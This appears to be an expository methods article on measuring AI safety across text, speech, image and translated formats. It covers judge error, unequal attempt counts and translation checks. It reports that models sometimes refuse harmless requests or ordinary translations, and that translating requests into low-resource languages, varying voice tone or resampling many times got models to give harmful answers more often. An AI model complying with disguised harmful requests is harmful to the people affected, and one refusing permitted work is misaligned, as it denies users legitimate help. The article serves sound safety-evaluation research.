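# Holding content fixed when comparing AI safety across input formats

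## Why one request can get different answers as text, speech, image or translation

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud, weapons or harassment. Most of that training, and most of the testing, uses typed English. People also talk to these models, send them screenshots and write to them in many other languages, so safety researchers compare how a model treats the same harmful request in several formats. A format is the form in which a request arrives, which can be typed text, speech, an image or another language. A version is one request in one format. The format effect is the change in a model's safety behaviour that the format causes when the request stays the same.

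Moving harmful requests out of typed text made models less safe in one 2026 comparison but not in another. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) tested three open models with the full wording of harmful requests placed in an image. Harmful answers were 11.6 percentage points more common than with typed text alone, and 7 points more common than the average across four baselines, three of which already put part of the request into an image. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared typed requests with spoken ones and found refusals about as common in speech as in text. Google's Gemini-3-Pro refused more of the English requests when they were spoken (92.1%) than when they were typed (82.5%).

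Both findings can be true because they concern different formats, models and requests, and one counts harmful answers while the other counts refusals. VoxSafeBench also counts harmless evasions as refusals, so some of Gemini's extra ten points may come from answers that missed the request altogether. Interpreting either number requires knowing how the request was handled before the result was counted.

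### How each format reaches the model

A language model computes on lists of numbers, called vectors. A program called a tokenizer splits typed text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a learned vector for each token.

An image first goes through an encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, which divides it into small patches and turns them into vectors. The language model processes these vectors alongside those of any text. In Qwen2.5-VL, one of the models that Lee and colleagues tested, each visual token covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels, so an image of 336 by 336 pixels becomes 144 tokens. If the image contains a sentence, the model has to recover the words from the patches.

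Speech models use an audio encoder to turn short slices of a recording into vectors, which carry the speaker's voice and the background noise along with the words. Some voice assistants instead run a speech recogniser first and pass its transcript to the language model. The model then receives a spoken request as ordinary text, perhaps with errors, so comparing speech with typing tests the recogniser as much as the model.

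A translated request needs no extra encoder and goes through the same tokenizer as English, but its tokens are distributed differently. The tokenizer often splits text in a "low-resource" language, one with little written material online, into more and shorter pieces, and those pieces appeared far less often in the model's training data.

In all of these cases, the usual reason for expecting a format effect is that a model may learn from its general training to follow requests in a format that its safety training covered little or not at all. This explanation is plausible, but a difference between two measured rates doesn't confirm it.

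### What researchers count

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines to fulfil. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get an answer labelled harmful. Because a test can produce thousands of answers, researchers usually label them with a judge model, a language model that sorts answers into refused, harmful and harmless. Some studies use human annotators instead.

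Refusal and attack success rates don't add up to 100%, because a model can also give a harmless answer to a harmful request or deflect it. A deflection neither refuses nor addresses the request, often because the model misunderstood it. Neither rate distinguishes a deflection from a careful, harmless reply, so researchers need a separate comprehension check. This tests only whether the model recovered what the request asked, for instance by having the model transcribe it. Researchers can also use a benign twin, a harmless request built in the same way as the harmful one, to see whether the model can follow such requests at all and whether it refuses them needlessly.

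### From source text to final label

Suppose a researcher has an English request for help with tax fraud and wants to test it in Yoruba, a West African language with some 42 million speakers.

Translating a request can change its meaning. The translation may use a milder verb, render an idiom literally, or pick the wrong sense of an ambiguous word. If the model then answers helpfully, it may be answering a more innocent question than the English one. The same can happen with speech and images when the recording or picture doesn't preserve the wording.

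Suppose the Yoruba is good. The model may still fail to understand it, and this is where a low harm rate misleads most easily. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, gave six models 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and native speakers scored a sample of the answers for harm and comprehension. Three of the models show how differently the same change of language can turn out:

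| Model | Language | Refusal rate | Attack success rate | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | English | 34% | 13% | 99% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yoruba | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | English | 47% | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yoruba | 1% | 41% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 69% | 13% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yoruba | 55% | 6% | 92% |

Qwen3-32B's attack success rate was twelve points lower in Yoruba because few of its answers were relevant to the request. It refused almost nothing, and only 8% of its answers showed any understanding of what was asked, so the lower rate alone doesn't show that the model was safer. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, clearly understood most of the Yoruba requests, but its refusals nearly vanished and its harmful answers more than doubled.

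The 50% comprehension score for GPT-4o-mini in English is surely too low. Annotators judged comprehension from the model's answers to the harmful requests, and a one-line refusal gives little evidence of whether the model understood. This probably explains why the score is close to the share of requests the model did not refuse (53%), and it is a good reason to test comprehension separately.

A model that understands a request may still treat it differently in another format. This is the format effect proper, and there is fairly direct evidence for it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. In lower-resource languages, models often answered harmful requests and still answered harmless ones, so a general loss of ability could not account for the missing refusals. The models' internal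 activations also separated harmful from harmless requests well above chance in all 23 languages tested. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) found that Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages, represented harm in nearly the same way across languages but refused unevenly. When they strengthened that internal signal while the model was writing, it refused many requests it had previously answered, which suggests that the signal helps cause refusals.

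Next, the answer goes to the judge, which can create a gap where the model's behaviour shows none. Two error rates describe a judge. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly harmful answers that it labels harmful, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly harmless answers that it labels harmful. If a share *p* of the answers is truly harmful, then

reported attack success rate = TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*).

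Suppose 10% of answers are truly harmful in both formats, and the judge catches 90% of them in both. If the judge's false positive rate is 2% for typed English and 12% for the other format, the reported rates of harmful answers are 10.8% and 19.8%. The nine-point difference comes entirely from the judge's false positives, because the model behaved the same way in both formats.

Judge models lose accuracy outside English. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) checked fourteen of them against human labels for *ROK-FORTRESS*, a benchmark from Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute. Nearly all agreed with people less on translated Korean than on the original English. For Claude Opus 4.5, Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.80 to 0.65. A lower kappa doesn't show whether a judge overcounts or undercounts harm, so the error could widen or narrow a reported gap.

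The last reason is chance, since a different sample of requests would have given slightly different rates. Anyanwu and colleagues computed their rates from 2,160 scored answers, or about 120 per model and language. In the table, Gemini 2.0 Flash drops from 13% attack success in English to 6% in Yoruba. If the two samples are treated as independent, the 95% margin of error on that difference is a little over seven points, so the drop could be noise. Models also vary between runs on identical input when their settings allow randomness. Wang and colleagues repeated part of their benchmark at several such settings and found standard deviations of up to 5.4 points between runs.

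A gap between two formats can come from changed meaning, failed understanding, a real difference in safety behaviour, judge error or chance. Several of these can occur at once, and they can cancel each other out. For example, a model might understand every English request and give harmful answers to 10% of them. In translation, it might understand only half of the requests, give harmful answers to 20% of those and deflect the rest. The attack success rate would be 10% in both languages, even though translation doubled the rate of harmful answers among the requests the model understood.

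### The first findings and the newer models

The best-known early result comes from Yong, Menghini and Bach's *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023). They machine-translated 520 harmful instructions into twelve languages, gave them to GPT-4, translated the answers back and had people label them. GPT-4 complied with about 1% of the instructions in English, 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. Their headline figure of 79% counts an instruction as a success if it worked in any of four low-resource languages, so it compares the best of four attempts with a single attempt in English. But pooling four high-resource languages the same way gave only 11%, so the extra attempts don't explain the result.

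Yong and colleagues also used a third label, "unclear", for answers that neither engaged with the instruction nor refused it. About two thirds of the answers in Hmong and Guarani got this label. GPT-4 sometimes just named the language or translated the text, and in one kind of error it mistook a computer "script" for a theatre script. The researchers did not establish whether bad translation or GPT-4's weak grasp of the languages caused these answers, so the data do not separate changes in meaning from failures of understanding.

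According to *Minionese* (2026), Deng and colleagues (2024) found that unsafe answers were about three times as common in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. MM-SafetyBench (2024), an image benchmark, put key phrases of harmful requests into pictures, and Lee, Yoon and Kim later extended it. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) covered both sound and images. It computed refusal and attack success only over answers in which the model had understood the input, because misunderstanding would otherwise inflate the safety scores. VoxSafeBench later used matched typed and spoken requests.

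*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that plain translation into low-resource languages is no longer an effective way to get past newer models' safeguards, although poor machine translation accounted for some of the low harm rates in the study.

In some tests, English has drawn more harmful answers than other languages, reversing the older pattern. ROK-FORTRESS cites a study in which some frontier systems gave harmful answers more often in English than in lower-resource languages, which the study attributes partly to the limited abilities of weaker models. ROK-FORTRESS's own requests use elaborate framing to elicit an answer. Averaged over 14 models, the Korean versions scored about ten points lower than the English ones on a 100-point harm scale. When the researchers removed the framing, Korean still scored slightly lower than English on closed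 models but scored higher on open ones. Kompella and Mahajan found that Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model released in 2025, still complied with harmful requests far more often in Indian languages than in English.

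## Deciding what to compare and what to keep the same

If a model gives harmful answers to 20% of the spoken requests in a test and 10% of the typed ones, researchers usually want to draw a broader conclusion, such as that the model is less safe when people speak to it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain when such a conclusion follows. They treat each rate as an estimate of a target quantity, the exact population value the researcher wants to know. To define it, the researcher has to specify what counts as a harmful answer, which population of requests the test set represents, and under what conditions those requests reach the model, including how many attempts each one gets. One such quantity is the probability that a particular model gives a harmful answer to an English request for help with fraud, drawn from those people really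 send, when a calm adult voice reads it out once.

Two rates can be compared only if the quantities they are meant to measure are comparable and each rate measures its own quantity validly. Chouldechova and colleagues explain comparability with an example from medicine. If more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better, and a larger trial wouldn't help. Comparing a published attack success rate for speech with one for text has a similar flaw if the two come from different sets of requests, because one set may be more blatantly harmful than the other.

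Measurements can be invalid even when they target the same quantity in every format. The judge model may make more errors in one format than in another, or the requests may be less harmful than their label implies. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier jailbreak study had counted as violating OpenAI's policy on political activities. Only one would clearly have broken the policy if the model had complied; seven were borderline and two broke no rule. Using the same procedure everywhere doesn't guarantee validity either. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a researcher measuring toxic speech in Canada needs a single definition of toxicity but different tools for English and French. Similarly, a comparison between English and Yoruba needs one definition of a harmful answer and perhaps two judge models.

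### Unequal numbers of attempts

The main worked example in Chouldechova and colleagues' paper compares two jailbreak methods, which are techniques for getting a model past its refusals. The developers of the newer method had reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, against 31% for the older one. But for each request, they generated only one final answer with the older method, while with their own they sampled 392 answers, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the one most likely to count as a success.

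If each attempt at a request has the same independent probability *p* of producing a harmful answer, then

probability of at least one harmful answer in *K* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

For *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, this comes to 0.98. A request that fails 99 times in 100 would almost always count as a success under the newer method's rule and as a failure under the older one's. The 89% and the 31% estimate different quantities, so they can't show which method works better. Repetition alone can greatly raise the measured success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. Their main evaluator counted no successes when each request got one answer, but with 100 answers per request, it counted a success for half of the requests.

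Cross-format tests can easily give one format more attempts than another, because some formats allow many versions of the same request. A typed request has one version, but a researcher can record the same words in six voices or render them in ten combinations of font and colour. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 5% of the time in both text and speech. If the researcher types each request once but counts a spoken request as successful when any of six recordings gets a harmful answer, the expected rates are 5% for text and 26% for speech. That is a gap of 21 points, even though the format has no effect.

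The simplest remedy is to make one attempt per request in each format. Making the same number of repeated attempts in each is also fair, but the result then depends on how risk is spread over the requests. Suppose every typed request has a 10% chance of getting a harmful answer on each attempt, while one in ten spoken requests always gets one and the rest never do. After one attempt, the share of requests that have received a harmful answer is 10% in both formats. After ten, it is 65% for text and still 10% for speech. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed a similar effect with two jailbreak methods on GPT-4.1-mini. The method that was weaker on a single attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. Anyone reporting a best-of-*K* rate should therefore state *K*, the number of attempts,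 and include the one-attempt rate.

Sometimes the attempts are already unequal, for instance because some recordings proved unusable. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, describes an estimate that brings requests to a common number of attempts. If *c* of a request's *n* recorded attempts gave a harmful answer, the chance that a random selection of *k* of them includes at least one is

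1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With *k* = 1 this is simply *c*/*n*. The researcher then averages over requests. Pooling all attempts would give more weight to requests with more recordings: if one request yields 8 harmful answers in 10 attempts and another yields none in 2, the pooled rate is 67% but the average over requests is 40%.

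### Three kinds of sameness

Comparable quantities also require that both versions carry the same request, and what "the same" can mean depends on the format.

Speech and typographic images can keep a request word for word, so transcribing either should give back the original text. Researchers still have to choose how the words sound or look. For a recording, they choose the speaker's age, accent, speed and mood, and for an image, the font, size, colour and background. A recording also loses capitals and quotation marks.

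These details can affect a model's behaviour even when it reads the words perfectly. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) put knowledge and mathematics questions to 15 models as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two, and kept only questions that the model had transcribed without error. GPT-5-mini, the most consistent model, gave the same answer in all three forms 91% of the time, while the least consistent did so 7% of the time. Colour and resolution affected performance, but font did not. The study did not test safety, but it shows that the same words, correctly read, can lead to different behaviour in different formats.

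A translation replaces the words, so the researcher has to specify which parts of the meaning must stay the same. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, had two judge models check the requested action, its target, any constraints and the actionable content. These checks still allow changes in length, idiom, formality and any ambiguity in the original. For example, several of the political requests that Chouldechova and colleagues examined begin with "Can you", which may be a question about the model's ability or a request to act. A translator may have to choose one meaning, which slightly changes the request.

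A version can also be only partly translated, in which case "translated into Spanish" is too vague a description. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared translating only the instruction (such as "write a script") with translating only the harmful content, leaving the rest in English. In an exploratory test in Spanish, Mistral Small 4's refusal rate differed by 13.7 points between the two versions. For GPT-5.4-mini, the estimated differences stayed within 2 points of zero.

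**Same object depicted.** A request about obtaining a prescription drug illegally can name the drug, or it can show a photograph of the packet and refer to "this". The object is the same, but the photograph doesn't settle whether the request is about a brand, a type of medicine or just some pills, and the surroundings may suggest a hospital or a street corner. A photograph also can't easily express what the user wants done, so the request still needs typed or spoken words, which means it mixes two formats. Many requests, such as one for a defamatory letter, have no natural picture. A comparison with text should use only the requests that the researcher could depict, and its conclusion applies only to those requests.

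### Tone, accent, politeness and layout

Some features seem to belong to both the format and the request. A workable test is whether the feature would change what a good answer looks like. If it would, it is part of the request, and both versions must include it. Otherwise it is part of the format, and the researcher should hold it constant or vary it deliberately, and report the choice.

Tone of voice can count as content or as format. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, had a speech synthesiser read 520 harmful requests in six emotional tones, keeping the words and speaker characteristics the same. An angry request for help with a crime should get the same refusal as a calm one, so tone is part of the format here. SALMONN 7B, an older open model, gave harmful answers to 24% of the typed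 requests, 34% of those in a neutral voice and 22% of those in an angry voice. Results from one voice are therefore weak evidence about speech in general, since a researcher would have reported a ten-point format effect from the neutral voice alone but almost none from the angry voice alone. The most dangerous emotion also differed between models. *AOR-Bench* (2026) found that faster speech made needless refusals more common in Gemini-2.5 and less common in MiMo-V2-Omni.

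In other cases the voice changes the right answer. Wang and colleagues asked harmless questions, such as how to use a power drill, in a synthesised child's voice. GPT-4o-Audio answered all of them as if an adult had asked. When the researchers gave text models the same questions with the added sentence "The speaker is a child", the safest of three models took the speaker's age into account 92.5% of the time. The typed version of such a question has to include that sentence, because the transcript alone is a different request, which a model can appropriately answer more freely.

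Accent is easier to classify, since a request for help with fraud deserves the same answer in any accent. But typed text has no accent, so no recording is its neutral counterpart, and a test with one accent supports a conclusion only about that accent. A dialect with its own vocabulary or grammar also changes the words, so a version in that dialect is a translation.

Politeness is a particular problem for translators. Korean sentence endings mark the relationship between speaker and listener, and *LoCar* (2026), a study of in-car assistants, lists three styles in common use, from formal to intimate. English doesn't require this choice, so no Korean version is neutral in the way the English one is. For *Same Intent, Different Actions*, Kim (2026) wrote 52 harmful tasks in six Korean forms and gave them to three Qwen3 models that could act through simulated tools. Qwen3-32B broke a safety rule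 in 5% of runs with the neutral form, 2% with the honorific form and 15% with the urgent form. The difference between the neutral and honorific forms is five runs out of 156, too few to show that honorifics make the model safer.

The urgent form also told the model to skip procedural checks, and this extra instruction made it a different request. When Kim removed the instruction, urgency still led to more violations than a matched neutral form in all three models, but none of the differences was statistically significant. For an ordinary translation test, it is sensible to write every request at the same level of politeness, one that users would use with an assistant.

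There is less evidence on page layout, and the closest is van Sprang and colleagues' results on colour and resolution. By the same test, margins and line breaks are part of the format. A government letterhead is part of the content because it implies that a government is asking, so the typed version would have to include that claim too. Plain black text on a white background, which van Sprang and colleagues used in their main test, adds the least to the words themselves.

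### Two questions that need different designs

Even when the versions are well matched, the design depends on the research question. A researcher may want to know how a deployed system behaves in each format, or whether the format changes the model's safety decision once the model has understood the request.

A researcher studying a deployed system tests the product as users find it and counts every request, including those the product misunderstands. A safety gap between formats can then come from any part of the product, including the model. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing GPT‑Live* that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a model from the GPT-4o era until July 2026; its replacement passes harder questions to GPT-5.5. Anyone who compared spoken with typed ChatGPT before that change was probably comparing two models. A difference between models can easily outweigh the effect of format. *RedVox*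 (2026) tested speech models in several languages and formats and found that the choice of model mattered most, with the odds of a harmful answer about 30 times as high for Voxtral as for GPT-realtime2. A regulator or a parent can learn from such a comparison what users face, but not what causes the gap.

To isolate the safety decision, the researcher gives both versions to the same model under the same settings, runs a separate comprehension check and keeps only the requests that the model understood in both formats. If each format kept its own set of understood requests, the two harm rates would describe different requests. Nawal and colleagues met this problem with models that can fetch a web page for the user. Ten models fetched the page for 47% of harmful requests in English and 67% on average in six other languages, so harm rates among the fetched requests were not directly comparable.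 They therefore repeated the analysis on requests where a model had fetched the page in both languages. In the four closed-weight models, harmful answers were still 19 to 39 percentage points more common in each of the other languages than in English.

Filtering changes the population of requests being compared. Zhou and colleagues sampled 300 harmful requests, and 190 passed the automatic checks on all their mixed-language versions. None of the 45 copyright requests passed. Those checks covered how the versions were built and what they meant, but a comprehension filter can also remove whole categories. If a model misunderstands most technical requests in Hausa, the filtered result is weak evidence about technical requests, and the definition of the target quantity should state that restriction.

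### Settings to fix or record

Official guidance leaves most of the remaining choices to the researcher. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes refusal testing from its scope. The right choice for each setting depends on which of the two questions the test is meant to answer.

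| Setting | To isolate the format effect | To describe a deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Same text in the same language | The product's own |
| Accompanying instruction | Equivalent wording with every version | Whatever users normally add |
| Sampling | Same temperature and number of attempts | Product defaults, same number of attempts |
| Reasoning mode | Same in every format, ideally tested both on and off | As the product sets it |
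| Answer length limit | Same limit, high enough that few answers break off | The product's limit |
| Answer language | Fixed by an instruction, or recorded | Left to the model and recorded |
| Filters outside the model | Off where possible, with blocked answers recorded separately | On, with blocked answers recorded separately |

The language of the system prompt is easy to overlook. When Nawal and colleagues translated the system prompt and tool descriptions, the share of harmful requests for which four closed-weight models fetched pages rose by 5.8 to 12.1 percentage points. Keeping the system prompt in English isolates the effect of the request's language, while translating it is closer to how a product would be adapted for a local market.

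Recordings and images often need a typed instruction, such as "answer the question in the recording", and that instruction may affect refusals. Running the typed request with and without an equivalent instruction shows how large this effect is. Researchers can also add a cue by accident. In Kim's test, the background information given to the model with each harmful task included a label naming the form of the request, so the effect of the wording can't be separated from that of the label.

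The effect of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, depends on the number of attempts. In Chouldechova and colleagues' experiments on two Llama 2 models, the one-attempt rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as temperature rose. Testing at a temperature of zero removes most of the variation between runs, but users of a product with a higher default will see answers that the test never produces.

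Reasoning mode can reverse the difference between formats. Wang and colleagues asked models to choose between two equally qualified people and counted how often the answer stayed neutral. On English questions about competence, Qwen3-Omni stayed neutral 36% of the time in text and 18% in speech, while its reasoning variant stayed neutral 11% of the time in text and 22% in speech. These were fairness questions, and refusals may behave differently, but a comparison that left reasoning on for one format and off for the other could not show whether format or reasoning caused a difference.

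Comparisons also need to control the answer language, because a model may reply to a Hindi request in English. Nawal and colleagues kept the request in English, translated the web page and varied only the required answer language. The four closed-weight models gave harmful answers 50.3% of the time when they had to answer in English and 57.4% when they had to answer in the language of the page. Chinese and Hindi accounted for most of the increase. Translating the page alone produced no consistent increase.

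Many providers also run separate filters on what goes into a model and what comes out. A filter that scans typed text may miss the same words inside an image, which would produce a gap between formats even if the model treated both versions alike. Blocked and empty answers should have their own label. In Zhou and colleagues' test, Gemini returned 18 empty answers, two of them blocked by the provider. The researchers treated all 18 as missing data rather than as refusals. In a test of a deployed product, blocks should be included in the results because they are part of how the system responds.

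## Making and checking translated versions

A Yoruba translation shares almost no words with its English original, so a researcher who can't read Yoruba can't directly check whether it makes the same request. The researcher should therefore work in a fixed order: choose requests whose meaning can be kept in translation, translate them, check each one for meaning and then for naturalness, ask native speakers to review the result, and remove a request from every language if it failed in any. All of this should happen before the tested model answers anything, because someone who repairs or drops translations after seeing the answers may end up removing the ones that spoiled an expected result.

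### What counts as an equivalent translation

Psychologists have long faced the same problem when translating questionnaires. A word-for-word German translation of the item "I often feel blue" would be literally equivalent, but it wouldn't measure low mood, because "blau" is slang for drunk. A functionally equivalent item uses whatever German phrase conveys low mood.

The International Test Commission, an association for psychological and educational testing, published 18 recommendations as *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017). Hernández, Hidalgo and colleagues (2020), in *International Test Commission guidelines for test adaptation*, turned them into 29 criteria that a reviewer can check. Several apply directly to safety tests. At least two translators should work independently, and a committee should compare their versions and agree on one. The wording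 should be about as common and as difficult in both languages. A translation that replaces a drug's street name with a pharmacist's term fails this criterion, because a model may misunderstand the translated request only because the term is rarer.

Researchers cite the guidelines more often than they follow them. Hernández and colleagues describe an earlier review, which found that most studies that adapted a test and compared cultures had not followed the recommendations. A safety paper that cites the guidelines should also report how many translators there were and how they settled disagreements.

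A translated harmful request is functionally equivalent to the original if a native reader would recognise the same act, at the same severity, and expect the same answer. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) set a similar standard in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, where they translated seven English test sets into 11 languages. Their translations had to keep harmful intent without softening or intensifying it, and preserve the distinction between harmless and unsafe requests.

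### Requests that depend on local law, slang or culture

A request for help cheating the IRS, the US tax agency, is odd in Polish. The simplest fix is to edit the English before translating, so that both versions mention "the tax office". Legal differences are harder to handle because the language of a request doesn't identify which country's law applies. Growing cannabis at home, for example, is legal in some Spanish-speaking countries and a crime in others. The researcher can name the same country in both versions or drop the request.

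Slurs and slang have a force as well as a meaning, and *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a Meta study of toxicity detection, notes that they often have no direct equivalent in another language. If bilingual reviewers can't agree on a term of similar force, the request should be dropped. Requests whose harm lies in a particular English text, such as those for copyrighted lyrics, should also be dropped. When Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag translated HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, for *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), they left out the copyright category because the prompt alone doesn't define those requests.

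Cultural adaptation changes a request's details as well as its language. For example, it may replace an extremist movement known in the United States with one active where the target language is spoken. Neuwinger and colleagues made translated and adapted versions of HarmBench requests in 60 languages. The choice of version can reverse a finding. Apertus-70B, an open model, gave harmful answers to 8.5% of the original English requests, compared with an average of 13.0% for the translated versions and 6.0% for the adapted ones. It therefore looks less safe outside English on the translated set but safer on the adapted set. The two sets may also cover different requests, since the researchers adapted a request only where a local term fitted.

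Adapting requests to a country suits a study of how a product handles the harms that matter there. But in a test meant to isolate the effect of format, adaptation changes the request along with the language. A researcher who wants to keep adapted requests in such a test can also translate them into English. The researcher can then compare generic and local versions in both languages to separate the effect of the language from that of the local content.

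### Human, machine and language-model translators

Professional translators can judge how strong a slang term is and explain their choices, but recruiting native speakers for such sensitive work is slow and expensive, as Neuwinger and colleagues note. A common compromise is to have people review a machine translation. For *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety dataset in African languages, the researchers used Google Translate and then had annotators check accuracy, naturalness, meaning and cultural context.

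Machine translation can use a dedicated translation system or a general language model. Dedicated systems learn only to translate, so they have no refusal training that could interfere. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers systems for 1,600 languages, reports that they reliably preserved how toxic the source text was. But that test flagged translations that had become more toxic, so it would have missed one that softened an insult.

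Language models accept instructions such as "keep the tone and severity of the original", but they sometimes refuse to translate even ordinary text. *MultiSlav* (2025), a study of Slavic languages, reports that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of translations of a standard set of sentences, and PaLM-2 for 0.12%. All the blocked sentences touched on subjects such as drugs, explosives or racial stereotypes. Blocking also depended on the target language. A sentence about an exploding apartment was translated correctly into Polish, but the Czech translation triggered a filter.

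Refusals are more common with toxic text, and training can reduce them. The Meta researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on translation data, and the copy refused less often in every language tested. An automatic detector had flagged some of the original model's outputs as refusals. Annotators checked a sample of these cases and found that the copy had produced valid translations in all of them. But toxicity detection sometimes became less accurate in low-resource languages when it relied on the copy's translations, so a translator that never refuses may still translate badly.

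Softening is harder to measure than refusal because only someone who reads both texts can see it. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) reports that language models often neutralise harmful language or miss the tone of slang in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. The researchers therefore gave the model example translations, drawn from 20 sentences that people had verified in three rounds. Al Sahili and colleagues had a judge model compare their translations with the English, and it rated 99.6% as preserving the meaning. They treat this as automatic quality control, since the judge can also be wrong. Softening may therefore be common in slang and rare in plainly worded requests, but nobody has shown this by having bilingual readers compare the two kinds of text.

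The tested model should not translate its own test. If it refuses to translate the requests it most easily detects as harmful, the remaining requests are ones it is more likely to answer, so it will look less safe in translation than it is. Researchers should also use the same translator for every language where they can, and record its version and instructions.

### Back-translation

In a back-translation, a second translator translates the request back into English without seeing the original, and the researcher compares the two English texts. This is cheap, and the researcher doesn't need to know the other language. It catches missing sentences, reversed negations and many wrong words.

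Back-translation can also miss an obvious mistranslation. Suppose an English request asks how to forge a signature. The correct German verb is "fälschen" (to falsify), but a careless translator picks "schmieden" (to forge metal). The back-translator renders "schmieden" as "forge" and produces an English sentence identical to the original, even though the German version would confuse a German reader by asking how to hammer a signature into shape. If the model responds by discussing metalwork, the researcher may record a harmless answer to a harmful request.

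The correct translation might do worse on the same check, because "fälschen" could easily come back as "fake", which a strict comparison would count as a change. Back-translation works best for finding requests that need a closer look, and a German reader still needs to check the translation even when the match is perfect. Language models also tend to produce fluent English even from clumsy input, so the back-translation can hide how unnatural the translated request was.

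### Automatic quality scores

Quality-estimation models take the original and the translation as input and predict how a human would rate the translation's quality. CometKiwi and xCOMET are two widely used examples. Both give a score between 0 and 1, where higher is better, without needing a human translation for comparison.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, used both scores and human ratings. They studied whether safety training makes models less helpful in some languages than in others, and had GPT-4o translate harmless requests that look harmful. They scored 650 translations per language. For Korean and Chinese, native speakers also rated 50 translations per language from 1 to 5, once for how naturally they read and once for how faithfully they kept the meaning and cultural sense.

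| Language | CometKiwi-XL | xCOMET-XL | Naturalness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.83 | 0.94 | 4.38 | 4.76 |
| Arabic | 0.81 | 0.96 | not rated | not rated |
| Vietnamese | 0.79 | 0.95 | not rated | not rated |
| Thai | 0.79 | 0.94 | not rated | not rated |
| French | 0.79 | 0.96 | not rated | not rated |
| Chinese | 0.77 | 0.90 | 4.32 | 4.78 |

Yoon and colleagues argue that translation quality is an implausible explanation for their results, because CometKiwi scores vary by only about 0.06 between languages while the loss of helpfulness varies much more. This comparison is weak because the two measures use different scales, and a small drop in a quality score could accompany a large change in how models respond. The order of the languages is better evidence. Chinese has the lowest CometKiwi scores, so if poor translation caused the loss of helpfulness, Chinese should have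 had the largest loss. But in the main comparison of five languages, Chinese had the smallest extra loss relative to English on Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, the two models where the gap was clear.

The human ratings also cast doubt on comparing CometKiwi scores between languages. Chinese and Korean have scores at opposite ends of the range, yet their fidelity ratings are practically equal. A difference of 0.06 may arise because the scoring model works better in some languages than in others. Within one language, the scores can still help decide which translations a person should read first.

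Averages hide the errors that matter most in a safety test. If 5% of the translations lost their harmful meaning and each scored 0.3 lower as a result, the average would fall by only 0.015, a quarter of the spread in the table, but those requests would no longer test what they should. The prompts that Yoon and colleagues translated were also harmless by design, so the good ratings don't establish that GPT-4o handles openly harmful requests equally well.

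### Review by native speakers

A translation can keep the meaning of a request but sound unnatural, and this may affect the model's answer. *Minionese*, a benchmark in 18 languages, includes two sets of requests made with Google Translate. The first was translated from English into each language once, while the second was translated, translated back into English, and then translated again. For Korean requests to Aya Expanse 8B, an open multilingual model, the reported attack success rate was 14% with the first set and 51% with the second. A paper could describe either set as "machine-translated Korean". Some of the difference may come from requests that lost their harmful meaning in translation, since the benchmark counts any coherent answer that isn't a refusal as a success.

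Reviewers should first see the translation alone. They rate how natural it is, write down what it asks for and say how serious the request seems before comparing it with the English. A reviewer who has already seen the English can easily read its meaning into an ambiguous sentence in the translation.

Benign twins need this review as much as harmful requests do. Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts who were native or fluent speakers to judge prompts in 11 languages. The experts rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness. They agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the benign ones, often because a toned-down or fictional request still read as harmful. A model may be right to refuse such a twin, and counting that refusal as needless would exaggerate the model's caution.

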